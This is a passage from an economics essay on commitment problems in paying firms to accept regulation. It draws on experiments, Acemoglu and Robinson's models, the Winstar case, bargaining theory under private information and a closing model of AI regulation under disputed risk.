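| Whose promise was binding | Total payoff, predicted | Total payoff, observed | Rulers giving up power, predicted | Rulers giving up power, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 1.00 | 1.51 | 0% | 10.0% |
| The ruler's, with probability 0.25 | 1.88 | 1.53 | 0% | 3.8% |
| The ruler's, with probability 0.75 | 2.50 | 1.96 | 0% | 2.5% |
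| The citizen's, always | 2.50 | 2.01 | 100% | 51.3% |

The main prediction held. Compared with the game in which no promise was binding, the total payoff was 0.44 higher when the ruler's promise had a 75% chance of being binding, and 0.50 higher when the citizen's promise was always binding. Both increases are about 30% and statistically significant. Many players also understood that when only the citizen could make a binding promise, the ruler had to give up power for the pair to benefit.

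The predicted effect sizes were often wrong. Raising the probability from 0 to 0.25 should have added 0.88 to the total payoff, but it added 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. If governments and firms behave the same way, a small gain in credibility, such as a statement of intent in the preamble to a law, may produce no additional cooperation.

When no promise was binding, people cooperated more than the theory predicts, and citizens did some work even though the ruler could take everything they earned. Galiani and colleagues suggest that altruism and a wish to return kindness explain this. That seems reasonable for students playing for a few dollars, but a company's directors have less freedom to be generous with shareholders' money.

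At the other end, where the ruler's promise bound with probability 0.75, people cooperated too little. Rulers who kept power promised an average tax of 1.42, well below the 1.83 that the theory predicts. At that tax, a citizen who worked at full effort would keep 1.08 if the promise was binding, for an expected payoff of at least 0.81. Doing nothing earned 0.5, yet the average effort was only 0.62. Dislike of risk may be part of the reason, since a citizen who worked hard could end up with nothing if the promise did not bind. A firm that also dislikes risk would want more than the 4.35 a year calculated above.

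Rulers in the last version of the game refused for a different reason. The citizen's promise was certain, but almost half of the rulers turned it down because the offer was too low. Accepted offers averaged 1.19 and refused ones averaged 0.74. In theory, rulers should have accepted anything above 0.5, which is what a ruler earns when the citizen stops working. In practice, citizens kept working and the rulers who refused earned 1.02, so it was sensible to refuse 0.74.

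The second half of the double commitment problem appears in 13 rounds where a ruler gave up power although the citizen's promise was not binding, which the theory predicts should never happen. The paper reports that the citizens promised those rulers 1.94 on average and paid them 0.46. Thirteen rounds are too few for a precise estimate, but the shortfall makes it easy to see why most rulers kept power when the promise was not binding.

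The experiment supports Acemoglu's claim that credibility matters, apart from the other ways countries differ. It cannot show how much credibility matters for regulation, because the players knew the exact chance that a promise would be kept, whereas a firm negotiating with a legislature has to guess.

### Making the payment believable

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) lists four devices for making commitments: reputation, delegation, contracts and hardware. The first three have clear counterparts in politics. Governments can also change when or in what form they pay, so that the firm relies less on their promises.

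#### Paying up front

If the firm receives 40 on the day the rule takes effect, it does not depend on the next majority for payment. Paying upfront is the simplest remedy for the state's side of the problem, the risk that it will not pay as promised, and it works well for buying out a business that will close.

Paying in advance has two drawbacks. The government must find the whole sum at once, while the benefits arrive over decades. Many side payments also cannot be made in advance, because protection from lawsuits depends on how courts treat the firm in future years, and preemption depends on Congress continuing to override the states. These payments rely the most on later governments, though a government may prefer them because they do not appear in the budget.

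#### Letting payments and duties expire together

The government can instead make the rule last only as long as the payment, as a 2026 House draft on state AI laws did. In the running example, the rule costs the firm 30, or 1.5 a year when spread evenly over time. If the government pays the firm 2 a year, and the payment and the rule end on the same day, the firm gains 0.5 a year for as long as the arrangement lasts, so it should accept even if it expects the arrangement to end soon.

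This works only if the costs are spread over time. Suppose that half of the 30 is the cost of new equipment, which the firm must buy at the start and cannot resell. The remaining 15 amounts to 0.75 a year, so the firm receives 1.25 a year more than it spends. With a 0.9 chance of survival each year, this surplus is worth about 8.6, which does not cover the 15 already spent. An initial payment of 6.4 would close the gap. Combining the two remedies is much cheaper than paying for everything in advance.

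Even if the duty lapses when the payment stops, a legislature can cancel the payment and re-enact the duty, though it would have to do so openly and win a vote. The public also takes a risk, because it will lose a rule worth 5 a year if a later government stops the payment to save 2.

#### Tradable rights

A firm that receives permits it can sell can turn them into cash on the first day, but the price will reflect buyers' doubts about whether the permits will last. If buyers, like the firm, believe that the permits have only a 0.9 chance of surviving each year, permits that yield 2 a year will sell for 13.8, and the firm will be no better off than if it had kept them.

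Making the right tradable may help, because after a few years its holders may include banks, pension funds and firms that paid full price, all of whom would object if the government tried to cancel it. Acemoglu mentions work with Philippe Aghion and Fabrizio Zilibotti on how policies can create constituencies that keep them in place. Such constituencies would protect a bad payment as firmly as a good one, so a legislature should be fairly sure of the bargain before relying on them.

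#### Independent agencies

A government can delegate the payment to an agency whose members serve fixed terms and do not depend on the current majority. In Acemoglu's terms, this lowers q, because the people who must keep the promise change less often. English judges played a similar role once the king could no longer dismiss them at will.

An agency created by statute is only as independent as the legislature allows it to be. It can protect a promise from a new minister's whim, or from a majority too small or too busy to pass a new law, but not from a majority determined to change the law.

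#### Repeated dealing

Governments bargain with many firms over many years, so a government that breaks its word will pay more for the next agreement. Acemoglu's repeated game follows the same logic, but it relies on a threat that a regulated firm may lack. In that game, citizens can punish the ruler because they still control their own work. A firm that has given up its power to obstruct cannot punish the government in the same way. It depends on other firms to do so by refusing later deals, and they may decide that its case has nothing to do with theirs.

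Reputation is also least likely to make governments keep their promises in a crisis. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of countries that agree to share medical supplies and then come under great pressure to renege in a pandemic. A government that had promised to limit a firm's liability would face similar pressure after a disaster with many victims, which is when the firm would need the limit. The firm should therefore value the limit at less than the government's record of keeping promises in quiet years would suggest.

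### Promises that courts enforce

Independent courts can enforce some contracts against the state, so Acemoglu's claim that nobody can is too strong for countries that have such courts. The U.S. Supreme Court case *U.S. v. Winstar Corp* (1996) is a good test because one arm of the government had promised a regulatory benefit and another took it away.

In the 1980s, hundreds of American thrifts (savings banks that mainly lend for housing) were failing, and the federal fund that insured their deposits did not have enough money to close them all. The regulator, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, therefore encouraged healthy thrifts and outside investors to take over the failing ones by offering favourable accounting. A buyer that took on debts of 100 and received assets worth 80 could record the missing 20 as an asset called supervisory goodwill, and count it towards the capital that regulations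 required it to hold. This concession cost the government no cash and saved the insurance fund a great deal of money.

In 1989 Congress passed the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act to clean up the industry. The act forbade thrifts to count the goodwill toward their capital requirement, and buyers that had relied on it to meet the requirement suddenly fell short. Three thrifts sued for breach of contract. Regulators had already seized and liquidated two of them for lack of capital, and the third had survived by raising private money. Across the industry, some buyers raised new capital and many failed, according to the Federalist Society's *United States v. Winstar*.

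The government denied liability. It argued, among other things, that a contract limits the state's power to change the law only if it does so in unmistakable terms, and that a law passed for the general public cannot count as a breach. The Court ruled for the thrifts by seven votes to two.

The justices in the majority disagreed about why. Justice Souter, writing for four of them on this point, treated the contracts as a kind of insurance, under which Congress could still change the capital rules but the government would bear the loss if it did. He added that the power to make contracts is itself part of sovereignty, and that a government which could escape such agreements would find it harder to make contracts at all. This fits Acemoglu's theory well, since a state that can be sued has more to offer. Justice Scalia, writing for the other three, found this reasoning novel and unhelpful, because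 almost every contract makes a party liable if it fails to perform. He presumed that governments do not ordinarily agree to limit their legislative powers, but found that this one had unmistakably done so.

Winstar shows that a promise of regulatory treatment can be enforceable against the United States, even when the agency that made it had no power to stop Congress from breaking it. But the protection is incomplete. The Court awarded a right to damages but did not restore the accounting treatment, and its decision came seven years after the law, too late for the two thrifts that had closed.

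Other claimants waited longer. The change in the law produced about 122 related lawsuits, and some 33 were still pending in 2006, according to a U.S. Department of Justice brief. In the case the brief concerned, the courts decided that any breach was not material and that returning the investors' money would give them a windfall. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Castle v. United States* describes another case, in which a trial court awarded investors everything they had put into their thrift. An appeals court reversed the award and held that most of them had no right to sue under the contract.

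A firm can roughly estimate the value of this protection. In the running example, the risk of cancellation reduces the value of 2 a year from 40 to 13.8, a loss of 26.2. The firm needs 30, so it should accept if it expects to recover at least 62% of any cancelled payments through the courts, after legal fees and delay. A firm with a signed contract might expect to recover that much if it has enough cash to avoid bankruptcy in the meantime.

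Most of the benefits that legislatures offer whole industries are ordinary statutes rather than contracts, so the next legislature can normally repeal them without paying anyone. To give firms the protection of Winstar, a government would have to sign agreements with them individually, specifying who bears the risk if the law changes. These agreements would be more credible than a statute because breaking them would be expensive. That expense is also worrying, because a government that promised too much would leave its successors to choose between keeping a bad policy and paying a large bill.

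### When the firm breaks the deal

All these remedies protect the firm, but the public needs protection too, because a firm can take the payment, keep its lobbyists and campaign for repeal. This is the first half of the double commitment problem again, with the firm as the party that keeps its power and cannot credibly promise not to use it.

Suppose the government pays 40 up front, and lobbying leaves the rule with a 0.9 chance of surviving each year. The public's benefit of 5 a year is then worth only 34.5, which is less than the payment. The firm's cost of 1.5 a year falls from 30 to 10.3, so its profit on the deal rises from 10 to almost 30. Paying more of the money early protects the firm better, but it also increases what the public stands to lose if the rule doesn't survive.

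Timing favours the firm. Galiani and colleagues describe an autocrat who offers reforms during a popular revolt and dismantles them once the protests end. For a few months after an industrial accident, public anger can similarly give legislators the strength to impose a rule and firms a reason to accept it willingly. Five years later, when most voters have lost interest, the firms will still employ lobbyists who can try to weaken the rule.

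Once a firm has bought the equipment a rule requires, repeal would save it little, and it may prefer to keep the rule if new competitors would have to buy the same equipment. But a rule whose costs recur every year, such as an audit or a delay before each product release, gives the firm a lasting reason to want repeal.

Paying in instalments that stop if the rule is repealed gives the firm a reason to defend the rule, but also revives the firm's doubts about being paid. The firm can still weaken the rule without seeking repeal, by lobbying to cut the inspectors' budget or to have the agency read the rule narrowly. The instalments then continue while the public gets less in return. A government can guard against this by tying the payment to something measurable, such as completed inspections, rather than only to the existence of the law.

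The government might also ask the firm to promise not to lobby. In the United States such a promise would raise problems under the constitutional right to petition the government, and lobbying through a trade association would be hard to police. A deposit that the firm forfeits if it stops complying is more practical. Galiani and colleagues cite an experiment by Juergen Bracht and Nick Feltovich in which one player decided whether to invest and the other could either split the proceeds or keep them all. Before the investment decision, the second player could put money in escrow, to be forfeited if that player kept all the proceeds. A large deposit persuaded the first player to invest and the second to share, but a small one did not.

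## When regulation takes away power as well as profit

In the running example, the rule costs the firm 30, all of it in profit. Some rules also reduce a firm's political influence. An agency that gathers its own data no longer depends on the firm's experts, and a monopoly that the government breaks up has less money to spend on lobbying. A firm facing such a rule must also consider how it will fare in later disputes, so it may want far more than its lost profit in return for accepting it.

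Acemoglu and Robinson (2002), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, argue that powerful groups mind losing power more than losing income. Suppose a reform would make a country richer but reduce the income of the landowners who run it. If the landowners stay in power, they can make up their loss by taxing the people who gain, so they have little reason to object. If the reform is likely to remove them, they can't count on those taxes, and the new rulers would have no need to compensate them, which is half of the double commitment problem. The landowners may therefore block the reform.

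Acemoglu and Robinson call this the political replacement effect. The name comes from Kenneth Arrow's argument that a monopolist has less to gain from an invention than a newcomer does, because some of the monopolist's new profit only replaces profit it already earns.

### When a ruler blocks change

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a ruler lives by taxing the citizens' output. Each period has four steps.

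1. The ruler decides whether to adopt a change, such as a new technology or better courts. The change costs nothing and multiplies output by α, which is greater than 1.
2. Everyone learns how much it would cost to replace the ruler. The cost is random, and it can be negative if he is incompetent.
3. The citizens keep the ruler or install a rival, who will always adopt the change.
4. Whoever is in power collects the tax.

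Replacing the ruler costs an average share of output equal to γμ if he has refused the change and μ if he has adopted it. In both cases, the share is uniformly distributed within ½ of its average. A high μ means that incumbents are hard to remove. The parameter γ is at least 1, and a higher γ means that the change would destroy more of the incumbent's advantage.

Acemoglu and Robinson give several reasons why change might make a ruler easier to remove. It may enrich a rival group, which can then pay for a challenge. It may also cause unrest in unfamiliar places, forcing the army to spread itself more thinly. And a ruler who has survived for years probably suits the old conditions but may not suit the new ones.

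If the ruler has adopted the change, the citizens replace him only when the cost is negative, so he survives with probability ½ + μ. If he has refused it, a rival would bring them a gain of α − 1, and they replace him whenever the cost is less than that. He then survives with probability ½ + γμ − (α − 1). A ruler who loses power gets nothing, so he adopts the change if

α(½ + μ) ≥ ½ + γμ − (α − 1),

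where neither probability can go below 0 or above 1. The left side is multiplied by α because he will have more output to tax.

Suppose that the change raises output by 10% (α = 1.1) and halves the incumbent's advantage (γ = 2).

| Incumbent's advantage (μ) | Chance of keeping power with the change | Chance without it | Value to the ruler with the change | Value without it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
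| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.40 | Adopts |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.825 | 0.90 | Blocks |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.00 | Adopts |

The weakest ruler adopts the change because the citizens would probably remove him if he refused. The strongest adopts it because he collects more tax and nobody can remove him either way. The ruler in the middle is fairly safe now and would be less safe afterwards, so he blocks the change, giving up the extra revenue to protect his position. With these numbers, rulers block the change when μ is between about 0.17 and 0.41. If the change raised output by 30% instead of 10%, no ruler would block it.

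The result also depends on the ruler's other income from holding power. Many rulers have income from land or privileges that does not grow with the economy. At μ = 0.15, a ruler keeps power with probability 0.65 if he adopts the change and 0.70 if he refuses, and the extra tax revenue is just enough to persuade him to adopt it. But if he also has fixed income from office, and expects it to exceed 30% of his tax revenue, he blocks the change. A better-educated workforce makes blocking less likely, because it raises the productivity of industry relative to the old sources of income.

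A foreign threat can make a ruler more willing to modernise. The ruler with μ = 0.25 blocks the change when he has only his citizens to fear. Suppose a stronger economy would raise his chance of escaping invasion from 0.80 to 0.88. Adopting the change is now worth 0.825 × 0.88 = 0.726 to him, and refusing it is worth 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72, so he adopts it.

### Railways and revolution

Acemoglu and Robinson use the model to interpret the uneven spread of industry in the nineteenth century.

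Landowning aristocrats dominated British politics and did not resist industrialisation, although it reduced the value of their land. The House of Lords protected their interests into the twentieth century, and they gradually gave other classes the vote. Many also had money in trade, so they shared in the gains.

The landed nobility of Prussia, the Junkers, at first opposed factories in the east of the country because they feared the workers would become socialists. They softened after the revolutions of 1848, when they allied with the industrialists. From 1871, Prussia held 17 of the 58 votes in the upper chamber of the new German Empire, which in effect let its conservative elite block national laws it disliked. Later in the 1870s, the Junkers obtained tariffs that protected them from falling land rents. They had kept their power and used it to compensate themselves, much as Acemoglu and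 Robinson's argument would predict.

The rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary also controlled their governments, but they were afraid of revolution. The Austrian emperor Francis I refused to approve a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". In Russia, the finance minister of Nicholas I rejected railway proposals because he thought railways would encourage "frequent and useless travel". The nobles of both empires drew large incomes from peasants who were bound to the land, and they could lose that land in a revolution.

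Russia's policy changed after its defeat in the Crimean War. Alexander II freed the serfs, reformed the courts and began building railways on a large scale, because he believed that backwardness had left the country open to attack. Industry grew quickly, and so did a discontented urban working class. These workers took part in the revolution of 1905, so the earlier fears had some basis.

The United States is the example of strong competition. It had no landed aristocracy comparable to Europe's, and 56% of adult white men voted in the 1828 presidential election. Politicians who depended on those voters subsidised railways heavily.

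These cases are good evidence that rulers blocked railways and factories for political reasons, since some rulers said so. The cases are weaker evidence that the most and least secure rulers accept change while those in between resist, because Acemoglu and Robinson have no independent measure of how secure each ruler was. Ottoman sultans and Chinese emperors look very secure, so the model seems to predict that they would welcome industry, but they often obstructed it.

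Acemoglu and Robinson reply that these rulers were less secure than they looked. After Sultan Selim III tried to reform the army and the tax system, the soldiers, judges and landholders who stood to lose deposed him in 1807. The rulers of China's last dynasty were foreign conquerors who faced a constant threat of disorder. Acemoglu and Robinson may well be right, but if historians can decide that an elite was insecure after seeing what it blocked, almost any case can be made to fit the theory.

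Other details also fit the model poorly. The 1848 revolutions hit Germany as hard as Austria-Hungary, and the Junkers became secure only through an alliance that the model does not explain. Austria-Hungary began to promote industry after a revolution at home, but this is hard to count as support for the theory, because in the model more domestic danger can make a ruler either more or less willing to accept change, depending on where he starts. Acemoglu and Robinson themselves call for quantitative measures of political competition and of elites' attitudes to technology.

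### Firms and ruling elites

Economists such as Simon Kuznets and Mancur Olson had a simpler explanation: groups block progress because it costs them money. Acemoglu and Robinson object that a group strong enough to block a change should be strong enough to take a share of the gains. This is convincing for landowners who control a parliament, but less so for a firm, which may be able to stop a bill but not to tax the people who would benefit from it. The firm therefore has a good reason to resist even a rule that reduces its profit but not its power, unless the government pays it.

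A firm also has less to lose than a ruler. In the model, a deposed ruler gets nothing for the rest of his life, whereas a firm that loses its influence still has its customers, and its shareholders usually own other shares. The firm's loss should therefore be easier to compensate. A firm that depends on political favours, such as an import quota or a monopoly licence, is more like a ruling elite, because its profits may disappear along with its influence.

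If the model's pattern holds for such firms, the hardest to win over will be those that have a lot of influence now and expect the rule to reduce it. A firm that is certain to keep its influence risks losing only profit, and one that expects to lose its influence anyway has little reason to resist the rule to protect it.

### The price of lost influence

Suppose the firm in the running example has influence worth 200 to it, because officials grant it subsidies and favourable rulings. The rule lowers its chance of keeping this influence from 0.9 to 0.5. The firm then expects to lose 0.4 × 200 = 80 in influence as well as 30 in profit, so the least it will accept rises from 30 to 110.

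The public's original gain of 100 would not cover the 110 the firm now needs. But if the favours cost the public as much as they are worth to the firm, the public also saves 80 when the firm loses influence, and its total gain is 180. Any payment between 110 and 180 then leaves both sides better off. The joint gain is still 70, because lost influence only moves money from the firm to the public. With equal bargaining power the payment would be 145, compared with 65 when the rule reduced only profit.

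A government that can pay 110 on the day the rule takes effect can therefore still make a deal. But the 180 consists of avoided accidents and favours that officials will not grant, spread over many years. Suppose the government can raise only 40 now and promises the other 70 later. By then the rule may have left the firm too weak to insist on payment.

A firm that expects to collect the later money only if it keeps its influence values the promised 70 at 35. The offer is worth 75 to it, short of 110. The government would have to promise 140 later on top of the 40 now, and paying in full would leave the public with nothing. If the firm expects to collect nothing once the rule is in force, no promise is large enough, and the joint gain of 70 is lost.

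One way out is to change the rule rather than the payment. The government might be able to get the same protection while leaving the firm a 0.8 chance of keeping its influence, for instance by giving it a seat on the committee that drafts technical standards. The firm then needs only 30 + 0.1 × 200 = 50. The public's gain falls to 120, but the joint gain is still 70, and the government is only 10 short of what it must pay at the start. The House of Lords and Prussia's votes in the upper chamber similarly helped landowners keep influence. But a firm with more influence is better able to weaken the rule later.

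### Giving way in small steps

Political scientists have studied the same problem between countries. A state that gives up territory to avoid a war has fewer resources to resist the next demand. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, notes that companies bargaining over market shares and parties bargaining over electoral rules may face the same difficulty.

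In Fearon's model, one state proposes a division of territory in each period, and the other accepts it or goes to war. The chance of winning a war depends on how much territory each side held in the previous period. Fearon found that as long as a small loss of territory changes the odds only slightly, the state under pressure gives up territory little by little instead of fighting before it becomes weaker. Each time, the state making the demands asks for just enough to leave the other indifferent between yielding and fighting. If territory adds greatly to military strength, the weaker state may end up with almost nothing.

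War can break out if states cannot divide what they are disputing, or if a small concession, such as giving up a mountain pass, would suddenly make one of them much stronger. That state would like to promise not to exploit its new position, but nobody can hold it to the promise.

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, the political scientist Robert Powell (2006) shows more generally that bargaining fails when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides together save by not fighting. Fearon had concluded that a jump of any size could cause a war between sufficiently patient states. Powell shows that this follows from Fearon's assumption that war causes a one-off loss, which is trivial next to an endless stream of benefits. If war instead destroys a fraction d of all future benefits, war is certain only if the chance of victory jumps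 by at least d/(1 − d). When war destroys a fifth of the benefits, that is a jump of 0.25, which is a large shift for control of one mountain pass to cause.

This gives a regulator a reason to move gradually. Suppose the government divides the rule into four yearly steps, starting with reports and ending with fines. Each step costs the firm 7.5 in profit and lowers its chance of keeping its influence by 0.1, so the firm needs 27.5 per step: 7.5 for the lost profit and 20 for the reduced chance of keeping its influence. Ignoring interest, a government that can raise 30 a year could pay for the whole rule over four years, even though it could not pay 110 at once.

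This works only if the firm can still block the later steps. If the first step leaves it too weak to do so, the government has no reason to pay for the other three, and a firm that foresees this will demand the full 110 at the start. Some powers, such as the power to order a plant to close, are also hard to divide into steps.

The best statistical evidence on shifting power comes from American state legislatures, a setting much closer to a regulatory bargain than tsarist Russia. Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* describes two studies by Rui de Figueiredo, one of them with Richard Vanden Bergh. A party that expects to lose control of a legislature but usually holds the governorship can protect its policies by giving the governor a line-item veto, the power to strike single items from a budget. De Figueiredo found evidence that parties do this. De Figueiredo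 and Vanden Bergh found that Democrats were more likely to impose procedural requirements on state agencies, such as public notice and judicial review, when they thought their control was temporary.

Both studies suggest that politicians who fear losing power will accept less flexible government to protect what they have. However, the studies are about political parties, and a firm may behave differently. Powell considers it an open question how often shifting power explains failed bargains. Shifting power causes bargains to fail only if the shift is very large, and a side that sees that it is losing power can spend more to defend it.

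### How incumbents regain lost power

*Persistence of Power, Elites and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) presents a later model in which incumbents may spend more to defend their power. It distinguishes legal power from de facto power, which comes from money, organisation or force. Landowners and workers compete over whether the country will have a free labour market or one in which landowners can coerce workers. When democracy gives workers more legal power, landowners invest more in de facto power, for example by lobbying or hiring paramilitaries.

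In the simplest version of the model, this extra spending completely cancels the effect of the reform, so coercion is as likely under democracy as it was before. The reform has a lasting effect if democracy limits what landowners can do with their de facto power, or if economic institutions are costly to change. In another version, political institutions are harder to change than economic ones. The result can be a captured democracy, which survives but chooses economic institutions that favour the elite.

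In *The Persistence and Change of Institutions in the Americas*, Acemoglu and Robinson use the American South as one example of how economic institutions can persist even when political institutions change. After the Civil War, the Constitution gave black men the vote. But within a few decades Southern states had taken it away from most of them through poll taxes, literacy tests and violence, and plantation owners kept a supply of cheap labour.

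A regulated firm can use milder methods: hiring former officials, funding the research an agency relies on, and lobbying for sympathetic regulators to be appointed. If it succeeds, the agency still issues rules, but they suit the firm.

This possibility changes the price of the deal. In the example, losing influence costs the firm 80, so it would spend up to 80 to get that influence back. Suppose that 40 is enough to restore its chance of keeping its influence to 0.9. The rule then costs the firm 30 in profit and 40 in lobbying, for a total of 70 rather than 110. If the government has paid 110, the firm comes out 40 ahead. The public still gets the rule, worth 100, but does not save the 80 in favours, so it loses 10 on the deal. If the firm also used its influence to halve the rule's protection, the public would lose 60.

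A payment between 70 and 100 would still have benefited both sides, as long as the agency enforced the rule in full. But to offer the right amount, the government would have to know how cheaply the firm could rebuild its influence, and the firm has a strong incentive to claim that it could not.

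## Disagreement over the price and the number of firms to be paid

A government and a firm can fail to agree on a price even if both keep their promises and the firm would lose only profit under the rule. The price depends on what each side expects to happen without a deal, and on the firm's actual loss, which the government may not know. It also depends on how many firms have to agree.

### What happens if the firm refuses

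In the running example, the payment halves if the rule has an even chance of passing without a deal. More generally, let p be the probability that the government imposes the rule anyway, without paying, if the firm refuses. Refusing then costs the firm 30p on average, so it will accept any payment above

30(1 − p).

If p is 0.9, the firm needs a payment of only 3. The most the public should pay also falls, to 100(1 − p), and splitting the gain equally gives a payment of 65(1 − p).

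The government's threat to impose the rule lowers the price only if the firm believes it. Suppose the rule is worth 100 to the public, and imposing it on an unwilling firm would lead to litigation costing the public 20. The public would still gain 80, so the firm should take the threat seriously. If the litigation would cost 110, the firm can assume the government is bluffing.

Threats of this kind have led to large payments. In 2002 American Electric Power bought all 90 houses in Cheshire, Ohio, for well above market value. Residents blamed fly ash from its power plant for health problems, and their lawyers had threatened to sue, though nobody had done so. Deryugina and colleagues find that in all but one of their cases where the polluter paid, it appears to have done so to avoid a court order.

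The two sides may also judge the threat differently. If the firm's lobbyists put p at 0.2 and the minister puts it at 0.8, the firm will demand at least 24 and the government will offer no more than 20. They fail to agree because each expects to do well without a deal, and at least one of them is wrong. A committee vote or a court ruling can bring the two estimates closer, so a deal that was once impossible may become easy within months.

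### When only the firm knows its loss

Now suppose the firm would lose either 30 or 90, and only the firm knows which. The government considers the two equally likely. The rule is worth having in both cases, because the public gains 100.

If the government offers 30, the firm accepts only if its loss is 30. The public gains 70 half the time, or 35 on average. If the government offers 90, the firm always accepts, but the public gains only 10. The government therefore offers 30, and half the time a worthwhile deal fails. It would offer 90 only if it thought the chance of a loss of 90 was above six in seven.

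A firm that would lose 90 cannot fix this by saying so, because a firm that would lose 30 would make the same claim if that raised the offer. The government could audit the firm's books, but an audit is worth at most 5, since knowing the true loss would raise the public's average gain only from 35 to 40. A threat to impose the rule lowers both prices, but the government still does better with the low offer. With p at 0.5, an offer of 15 leaves the public 17.5 better off on average than no deal, while an offer of 45 leaves it 5 better off. A refusal also does less damage under the threat, because the rule may pass anyway.

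*Information and the Coase Theorem* (Farrell 1987) uses failures of this kind as a counterexample to the Coase theorem. *The Invisible Hand and Externalities* (Maskin 1994) restates the argument with an apple-grower who wants to pay a beekeeper to keep more bees, which pollinate his trees. If the grower offered the full value of the pollination, the beekeeper would accept whenever more bees were worth keeping, but the grower would gain nothing. He therefore offers less, and the beekeeper sometimes refuses even when the extra bees would be worth their cost.

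Maskin attributes this failure to monopoly power, since the sole buyer of an ordinary good would also offer less than it is worth to him. With many growers and many beekeepers, the problem almost disappears, provided that beekeepers can keep their bees away from growers who do not pay. Gresik and Satterthwaite's *The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency* likewise finds that the loss from private information shrinks as the number of traders grows. These results are of little help to a government, which is the only buyer of a firm's consent and may face only a few sellers.

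Letting the firm make the offer might help. A firm that knows the rule is worth 100 to the public will ask for slightly less than 100, whatever its own loss, and the government will accept. Every worthwhile deal goes through, but the firm takes nearly all the gain. If the firm does not know the rule's value to the public, it may ask for too much and get nothing.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied bargaining in which each side alone knows what a deal is worth to it. They proved that no procedure can produce a deal whenever one is worthwhile, and only then, unless somebody takes part at an expected loss or an outsider subsidises the procedure. The theorem applies if each side's value can fall anywhere in a continuous range and the two ranges overlap.

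Suppose the public's gain and the firm's loss are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The best possible procedure produces a deal only when the gain exceeds the loss by at least 25. In one such procedure, each side names a price, and if the government's is higher, it pays the firm the amount halfway between the two. A firm that would lose 30 asks for 45. A government that values the rule at 50 offers about 42, so they miss a gain of 20. About 44% of worthwhile deals fail under this procedure, but because these are the least valuable ones, society loses only about 16% of the possible gain. A subsidy large enough to make every worthwhile deal succeed would cost 16.7 per negotiation, which is as much as the average possible gain from a negotiation.

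The theorem does not strictly cover the firm that loses 30 or 90, because both figures are below 100 and a fixed price of 95 would secure a deal in either case. The government offers 30 instead because it expects to keep more that way. Garratt and Pycia's *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that the theorem also fails if the parties dislike risk enough or if the payment changes how much they value money. That exception probably matters more to a farmer selling his land than to a government and a large company.

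The evidence fits the theory reasonably well. Deryugina and colleagues cite Colin Camerer and Eric Talley's review of laboratory experiments, which found that people were less willing to trade when one side knew more than the other. Libecap and Wiggins found that unequal information also hindered contracts between the oil companies they studied.

An offer can reveal information. *Peace Through Side Payments* (Lu, Lu and Riis, 2026) models two sides that can settle before a contest in which both pay for their efforts and only one wins, much like a lobbying fight. If the side that would pay makes the offer, they may settle, but the settlement is never secure. A payer with a lot at stake expects to do well in the contest, so it is tempted to offer a little less and risk a refusal. If the side that would receive the money names the price, a secure settlement is possible under some conditions,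 but only at the lowest value that the payer might place on winning. For example, a firm that thinks the rule is worth between 60 and 140 to the public has to ask for 60 to get a secure settlement.

### When nobody knows who will lose

The firm in these examples knows how much it would lose. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik 1991) shows that a reform can also fail when nobody is hiding information, because people do not yet know how it will affect them.

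Their example is a trade reform that helps one industry and hurts another. Suppose 40 of 100 workers are in the industry that will grow and 60 are in the one that will shrink. After the reform, 20 of the 60 move to the growing industry. The 60 workers now in the growing industry gain 0.2 each and the other 40 lose 0.2 each, so most are glad of the reform.

Before the vote, nobody knows which 20 will move. Each of the 60 has a one-in-three chance of gaining 0.2 and a two-in-three chance of losing 0.2, for an expected result of

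(1/3 × 0.2) − (2/3 × 0.2) ≈ −0.067.

All 60 vote against the reform, and it fails. They know that a majority would benefit, and they are neither confused nor afraid of risk.

The same uncertainty can lead voters to adopt a reform that most of them later regret. In another of Fernandez and Rodrik's examples, 90 people out of 100 expect to gain 0.015 each, but 70 of them end up losing 0.067 each. Over time, uncertainty favours existing policy, because voters can repeal a reform once they have seen the results, but if they reject it they never find out who would have gained and so have no reason to change their minds.

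Fernandez and Rodrik think this explains why business leaders in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey opposed freer trade, then defended it after authoritarian governments had imposed it. Antonio Ciccone replied in a comment with the same title, *Resistance to Reform* (2004), that the bias may be weaker than they thought. A reform encourages people to move into activities that benefit from it, and those people will then vote to keep it.

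A side payment could win the first vote. The 60 workers need 0.067 each, or 4 in total, which the 40 certain winners could pay out of their total gain of 8. But Fernandez and Rodrik warn that the majority after the reform may have reason to break the agreement, which is the same commitment problem. Paying before the reform takes effect would avoid it.

Firms may be in the same position as the 60 workers. A safety standard might help the firms that turn out to meet it cheaply, but each firm may think it probably will not be one of them. The government then has to compensate firms for losses that many of them will never suffer. A trial period would reveal which firms gain, but Fernandez and Rodrik show that people may reject a temporary reform that they would have accepted as a permanent one, because adapting to a temporary one is not worth the investment.

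### Disagreement about the danger

The parties may also disagree about how much harm the rule would prevent. In AI, for example, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about the technology, while Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, who like Hinton have won the Turing Award, have dismissed such fears as overblown.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, build this disagreement into a model with one AI developer and two periods. The developer expects its product to do less harm to others than the rest of society expects, and the regulator cannot observe how optimistic the developer is. Neither side can persuade the other by talking, because both hold their initial beliefs dogmatically. The developer can sell the product to everyone in the first period, or test it on a small group and decide in the second period whether to sell it to everyone.

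A tax on harm works badly here. If developers pay for damage after it happens, an optimistic developer expects to pay little and takes too much risk. A tax that the regulator sets in advance can correct the decision about full release, but may lead to too much testing beforehand. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the regulator should control testing and release directly. It would first approve the product or require a test of a specified size, then use the results to allow full release or order a withdrawal.

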